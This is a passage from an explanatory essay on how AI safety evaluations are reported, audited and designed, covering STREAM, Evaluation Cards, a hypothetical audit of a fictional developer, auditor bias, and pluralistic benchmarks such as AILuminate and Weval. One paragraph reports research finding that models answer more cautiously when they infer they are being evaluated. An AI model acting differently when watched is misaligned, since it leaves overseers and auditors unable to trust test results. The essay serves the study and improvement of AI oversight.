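Reporting standards let developers keep choosing the tests but make their choices easier to see. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what developers should disclose about benchmarks of chemical and biological weapons capabilities, including the number of questions, the safeguards active during the test, the uncertainty in the score, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. Under the standard, developers should also state which results would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered those conditions in advance.

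Audit cards, which McCaslin and colleagues describe briefly, record the circumstances of an evaluation, such as what computing resources and data the evaluators had and whether anyone reviewed their work. They would let readers distinguish a two-day test through a publicly available service from a two-month investigation.

Evaluation Cards, released in June 2026, automatically collect existing results and flag what is missing. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) applies them to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Each card shows whether the report gives basic settings for repeating the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable.

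About 96.5% of the model and metric combinations lacked at least one basic setting. The median benchmark had a completeness score of 10.7%, or about three of the 28 fields. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the cards' 5% threshold. Single-source scores may therefore be less certain than they look, although the few models and benchmarks that several organisations test may not be typical.

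The field for a link to a prior registration was empty on every benchmark's card. Some tests may still be registered, since the cards draw on sources that may not record registration.

| Device | What it helps prevent | Does it change who chooses the measures? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI auditing | Gaps in the developer's list | Yes, auditors can add or replace measures |
| Prior registration | Dropping measures or moving thresholds after the results | No |
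| Private content, public design | Training on the test questions | Only if an outsider builds the test |
| STREAM | Unclear reports of weapons-related benchmarks | No |
| Audit cards | Confusing a shallow evaluation with a thorough one | No |
| Evaluation Cards | Overlooking missing details and conflicting scores | No |

### One release from start to finish

Larkfield, the invented developer whose model solved 30% of the company's own hacking exercises, illustrates how these proposals would work together. Larkfield gives an auditor two tests: 40 hacking exercises with one attempt each, and 500 direct requests about self-harm. Its threshold for hacking is 50%.

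The auditor looks for what the list leaves out. Real attackers can try more than once, Larkfield's staff wrote all the exercises, and people in distress rarely make a single direct request. The auditor therefore adds three tests and registers them with an oversight body before running any. Under the plan, each exercise gets five attempts, and the model counts as below the hacking threshold only if the top of the 95% margin of error is under 50%.

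| Test | Who chose it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hacking exercises, one attempt | Larkfield | 12 solved (30%) |
| The same 40, five attempts | Auditor | 22 solved (55%) |
| 60 new private exercises, five attempts | Auditor | 36 solved (60%) |
| 500 direct requests about self-harm | Larkfield | 99% safe answers |
| 200 simulated long conversations about self-harm | Auditor | At least one unsafe answer in 18 (9%) |

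Larkfield's result on its own hacking test meets the auditor's rule, since 30% plus a margin of about 14 points is 44%, which is below 50%. The results of both of the auditor's hacking tests fail the rule. A result of 60% on 60 exercises has a margin of about 12 points, so the true rate could be slightly below 50%, but the rule counts that uncertainty against the developer. This gives the developer a reason to support larger tests.

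Larkfield objects that it set the 50% threshold for single attempts. The objection is fair because allowing five attempts makes the same threshold stricter. Under the proposal, the company can correct factual errors and put its objection on record, but it can't change the auditor's conclusion. The board receives the full report. The public gets a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. The exercises stay secret.

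Larkfield can still release the model. An audit gives customers, insurers and regulators better information, but it cannot stop a release unless a law, a contract or the company's own policy gives it that power.

### Auditors have biases too

An auditor who gains from finding failures may prefer dramatic ones. Auditors can make an unchanged model look less safe by publishing only the worst of many noisy results, just as developers can make it look safer by publishing only the best. Registering every measure in advance and publishing every result prevents both kinds of selection. Auditors who choose failures after seeing the results can repeat those tests with new prompts. If the model has not changed, the apparent decline would average zero in the repeated tests, while a real weakness would reappear.

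Auditors may also favour tests for certain kinds of harm. Those with non-public access have mostly studied weapons, hacking and deception. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophes. Such ties could influence which tests an evaluator thinks of first, though they don't make a result wrong. Using auditors with different backgrounds would help more than looking for one with no opinions.

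Models may also behave differently for auditors. Krywko describes research by Transluce in which models tended to answer more cautiously when they inferred that the user worked at an AI company. The effects were small on average, but they give auditors a reason to disguise who they are.

Some test details could help people build weapons. STREAM proposes that developers give those details to an independent third party, which confirms in the developer's report that it has seen them. Readers have to trust that third party, but this is better than relying on the developer alone.

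Cost is a weaker objection for large developers. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for California's main requirements. Delay is a more serious objection, because an AAL-2 audit takes months and a developer may release another frontier model in that time. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose reviewing slow-changing matters, such as governance, once or twice a year and examining new releases separately, with automatic monitoring in between. Staffing may still limit such audits, since they estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialised non-profits and government institutes.

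Reporting standards have a different weakness, because readers could take a complete report as evidence that a model is safe. A developer could fill in all 28 fields for a test that assigns scores at random. Reuel and colleagues state that their completeness score measures "adequacy not rigor", and they give no grades or pass marks. McCaslin and colleagues likewise limit STREAM to the quality of reporting. A developer that advertises a score of 100% in a press release may leave those warnings out.

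### Trials so far

Government testing has produced the clearest benefit so far. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety problems before models were released, and that the developers then fixed them. They also count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. METR examined Anthropic's methods and evidence, and read an unredacted safety document so that it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. METR mainly assessed evidence that Anthropic had supplied, so the review was more a check on the company's argument than a test of adversarial selection.

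OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. A rival has the skill and motive to find failures, but it may hold back if it expects the same treatment in return.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have built and begun testing a prototype process for outside assurance of AI systems. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) note that few resources for evaluating AI come with evidence that they are usable or effective in practice.

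A larger trial may follow. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors (*Schellman CEO*, Desai, 2026). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but Brundage and colleagues raised the same problem ten months earlier. They also hoped that by the end of 2026 the industry would be moving away from auditors who depend financially on the companies they audit, but under the White House deal each company hires its own auditors.

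## Proposals to include more people's judgments of harm

An auditor can add tests that a developer left out, but the auditor then decides what counts as a failure based on its own idea of harm. Under pluralistic selection, people with different values, expertise or exposure to harm help decide what to test and how to grade the answers. This goes further than consultation. For example, the clinicians who worked with OpenAI gave advice, but the company decided how to turn it into a policy.

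Supporters of these proposals want more people to make the value judgments in benchmarks. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), many benchmarks from roughly 2018 to 2023 presented those judgments as neutral measurement.

### When raters disagree

Many safety tests rely on people to label answers as safe or unsafe, and these raters often disagree. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed or maintained safety benchmarks. Some treated low agreement as a fault to fix. One of them, who works on mental health, used group discussions and several rounds of labelling to increase agreement among his experts, and said that even clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what counts as harm. Another participant considered safety subjective because stereotypes differ around the world, and wanted benchmarks to cover the full range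 of opinions.

Both views can be right, depending on the cause of the disagreement. Better training will improve the labels if one rater overlooked a sentence. But if one rater recognises an ethnic insult that another has never heard, training them to agree could remove useful information. Benchmark creators often avoid the problem by dropping borderline items, according to Li and colleagues' account of the review of 210 safety benchmarks. A benchmark built this way covers only the harms that raters already agree on.

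Five interviews cannot show how common each view is. Even a random sample of five developers would miss a view held by one developer in five about 33% of the time (0.8^5), and the researchers recruited these five through their professional networks and social media rather than at random.

### Differences between groups

In *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected enough ratings to compare groups of raters. They used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. Each of 123 American raters judged the chatbot's last answer in every conversation, and the researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work. Most labelling projects use three to five raters per conversation. A rating counted as "unsafe" if the rater objected to the answer on any of several grounds, such as harmful content, bias or misinformation. About 33% of the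 ratings were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and the rest were "unsure".

Which group agreed most among themselves depended on the formula. Latine raters agreed most by inter-rater reliability, which usually corrects for chance agreement, but White raters agreed most by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. Aroyo and colleagues also warn that they cannot fully separate sincere differences of opinion from mistakes and badly designed questions.

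*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed the same data by training models to predict each group's majority vote. Groups differed over how a chatbot should respond to misinformation, and over whether, when the stakes are high, it should refuse, gently redirect the user or give practical advice. A metric that rewards refusals therefore favours one side of a real disagreement. The paper does not claim that belonging to a group causes these views, and some of the apparent differences were between rules that led to the same verdicts.

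*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) analysed harm ratings of 66 items by 1,416 raters. In one of its statistical models, people aged 18 to 24 gave ratings about 0.30 points lower than people aged 25 to 34 (uncertainty interval 0.04 to 0.57). Women's and men's ratings barely differed. Cultural values were still associated with the ratings after the model accounted for age, gender and ethnicity, so a panel balanced on those three characteristics could still produce skewed ratings. The estimates for some ethnic groups were too imprecise to show whether their ratings differed.

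### One model, three ways to report the harm

Suppose that 80% of raters flag 5% of a model's answers as harmful, and the other 20% of raters flag 40%. The pooled rate is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%,

which is far from the rate in either group. A developer could report this result in at least three ways:

| What the developer reports | Result | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 12% | Every rater should count equally, and the panel has the right mix of people |
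| Highest group rate | 40% | The group that sees the most harm should decide, and the tester has divided people into sensible groups |
| Whole distribution | 5% among four fifths of raters, 40% among one fifth | Readers can decide for themselves how much weight to give each group |

The average changes with the panel even if the model stays the same. It would be 22.5% with equal numbers from both groups, and 5% if the tester recruited nobody from the smaller group. A majority vote on each answer can hide the smaller group's judgments even when its members take part. If the members of each group always agree with one another, the majority vote also gives 5%.

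Using the highest group rate protects people who have good reason to notice a harm that others miss, such as the targets of a particular kind of abuse. But the highest rate tends to rise as the tester adds groups. If ten groups have the same true rate of 12%, and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points, the highest estimate will average about 16.6%.

The distribution keeps the most information, but a developer can't decide from it alone whether to release the model. With a threshold of 15%, this model would pass on the average and fail on the highest group rate, so someone still has to choose between those measures. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) measures, among other things, the largest gap between groups. It does this for safety judgments made by AI models, but the measure works for human raters too. The gap here is 35 points, but it would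 be the same if the groups flagged 50% and 85% of answers, so it is only useful alongside the rates themselves.

### Two working schemes

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark that gives every model the same large test. It comes from MLCommons, a non-profit association whose board includes academics and companies. Weval, by contrast, is an open platform that collects many small tests written by its users. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that works on public input into AI, runs Weval, and CIP's *Democracy and AI* reviews the platform's first results.

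| | AILuminate, version 1.0 | Weval |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the harms | A working group open to anyone, but made up mainly of researchers and engineers | Whoever writes a test |
| Who writes the prompts | Three paid suppliers | The same contributor, sometimes with a public panel or local experts |
| Who settles disputes | The working group, by consensus; for individual labels, a majority of three raters | AI judges score the answers; people who disagree with a test can write another |
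| Who pays | MLCommons, with company sponsors | CIP, whose funders include Google.org, the Omidyar Network and the Future of Life Institute |
| Do developers use the results? | MLCommons has graded leading developers' models, which doesn't show that they act on the grades | CIP says so, but names no model that changed as a result |

### How AILuminate works

The working group chose 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, hate, self-harm and defamation. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on this version to fix problems in an earlier one that could have given people a false sense of safety. The suppliers wrote 24,000 prompts. Half are for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half secret for the official test.

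A group of AI models grades the official AILuminate test. To train some of them, MLCommons had three people label each answer in a sample. Under the guidelines, these raters had to apply the written policy regardless of their own beliefs. More people can therefore influence AILuminate by helping to write the policy. Requiring raters to follow the policy makes the labels more consistent and gives the people who draft it more power.

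Policies still need interpretation. AILuminate's rule on hate, for example, forbids answers that "demean" people because of sensitive personal characteristics. Suppose one rater in five finds an answer demeaning. Among three randomly chosen raters, nobody would find it demeaning about 51% of the time (0.8³). A majority would find it demeaning only about 10% of the time, so the AI graders would mostly learn that the answer is acceptable.

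Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the team wrote the prompts and guidelines in line with American cultural norms and held no public comment period. To prepare for later versions, MLCommons asked Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes. Tattle worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists, who could make up for the suppliers' limited knowledge of Indian culture.

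The grades don't depend on how much harm the public will accept. A model gets "Good" if its violation rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a reference based on two of the safest small open models. Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit of 0.1%, which allows at most 12 violations in the 12,000 official prompts. Relative grades are practical because they become stricter as models improve, but they can't show whether "Good" is safe enough for a particular use.

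MLCommons tested models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest in them, and sponsors could have their own systems included. The paper came out with the launch, too early to show whether developers changed anything in response. The industry participants Li and colleagues interviewed said their own safety evaluations relied on red-teaming, user logs and feedback instead of published benchmarks.

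### How Weval works

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) argues in *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* that a few people in a few places cannot write tests for every use of AI. CIP's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* gives the invented example of a doctor in Mumbai whose chatbot blames a patient's joint pain on malnutrition and poor sanitation. The doctor knows that the patient is well nourished and that an autoimmune disease is more likely. She could turn that knowledge into a test on Weval.

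A contributor to Weval writes prompts and lists what a good answer should contain. For example, a test might require a model to ask a clarifying question before it gives tax advice. The contributor can try the test on live models for free and then propose it for the public library on GitHub. Someone with editing rights must accept a proposal before it enters the library, so Weval's maintainers still control what appears there.

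By default, two AI models judge each answer against each criterion on a scale from 0 to 1. According to Weval's instructions, contributors can choose other judges and give some prompts more weight. For example, a model that scores 1.0 on one prompt and 0.25 on another averages 0.625, but its average falls to 0.40 if the contributor gives the second prompt four times as much weight. Contributors therefore have as much control over scoring as a developer has over an in-house test, though anyone can inspect the prompts, criteria and weights.

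CIP's test of political bias comes closest to fully pluralistic selection. About 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce its 400 prompts and 107 grading criteria. CIP reports more than 70% consensus across the political groups on what counts as bias. The remaining disagreement may be the hardest part to handle, and a single score would hide it.

CIP says that Weval's evaluations influenced model tuning, safety decisions and release planning in 2025. This is plausible, since CIP lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI among its partners, but the claim comes from the organisation that runs Weval.

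### Who takes part

People who volunteer to write AI tests are unlikely to be typical of the public, because they need time, internet access and some confidence that a technology company will listen. A panel can also be unbalanced by accident. If a fifth of the population flags 40% of answers and everyone else flags 5%, a representative panel would flag 12% on average. A panel with only 5 of its 100 raters from the first group would flag 6.75%. The tester could correct this by giving those five raters more weight, but five people's views would then represent a fifth of the population.

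Supporters reply that organisers can recruit people deliberately instead of waiting for volunteers. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) uses stratified sampling, which means recruiting from each of several groups, for its Global Dialogues, a series of public consultations on AI. More than 10,000 people in over 70 countries took part in 2025. In India, CIP and its partners pay workers to write and assess questions, and have collected more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages. Payment brings in people who could not afford to volunteer. It doesn't guarantee a representative panel, but a developer's own staff are unlikely to be representative either.

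### Comparability and capture

If every community writes its own test, nobody can easily say which model is safest overall. A model might score 0.8 on a maternal health test in India and 0.6 on an election test in Sri Lanka because the second test is harder. Weval is intended to complement broad safety benchmarks, not replace them. Each of its tests gives the same prompts to every model it covers, so people can compare models within a test. A hospital choosing a chatbot would probably find a comparison on relevant questions more useful than an overall ranking.

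An open platform also lets organised groups gain influence over the results. If a library had 100 tests and one group added 25 more, that group's tests would carry a fifth of the weight in any simple average. The group could do this without cheating, by writing sincere tests of its own priorities.

Expertise is hard to separate from advocacy. For example, Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Models Know What Women, Peace and Security Is* (2026) is a guest essay by two members of Our Secure Future, an organisation that used Weval to test whether models follow a set of principles on women in peacekeeping. The main finding is that models know the principles but don't mention them unprompted. Someone who shares the organisation's aims will see this as a failure, while someone else may think a model should answer only the question it is asked.

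Openness is the best defence against capture. Readers of a Weval test can see the criteria and decide whether they agree. This works less well once someone combines many tests into one score, so whoever publishes such a score should show how much each contributor adds to it.

AILuminate's working group decides by consensus, which stops one company from imposing a rule but may also let a determined participant block one. Employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia helped write the AILuminate paper, and their companies have an interest in how strict the test is. But these employees also know how the systems work and can persuade their companies to take the results seriously.

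### Dangers that lay people cannot judge

Most people can judge whether an insult is offensive, but very few can tell whether instructions for making a nerve agent would work. In the DICES data, the company's safety experts disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of the conversations. This comprised 30% that only the experts considered unsafe and 4% that only the majority of raters did. The ordinary raters may have missed dangers, but the experts came from the team that defines the rating guidelines, so they may have applied a stricter policy.

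AILuminate partly avoids the problem by not asking raters to judge technical accuracy. An answer with medical, legal or financial advice passes if it includes a disclaimer, even if the advice is wrong. This keeps grading simple, but an answer with a dangerously wrong drug dose could pass if it also recommends seeing a doctor. For self-harm, MLCommons asked psychiatrists at Stanford to label unacceptable answers that an average rater might miss, and it may use their work in a later version of AILuminate.

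Supporters can fairly reply that pluralistic selection includes people with different expertise, so it does not require the public to judge questions of chemistry. Chemists can judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, while a broader panel helps decide which harms to test for and how many harmless questions a model may refuse to prevent them. These roles are harder to separate in mental health, where a patient may notice that a technically correct answer sounds cold or humiliating. Experts also disagree in that field, so a benchmark that relies on them should also publish the spread of their ratings.
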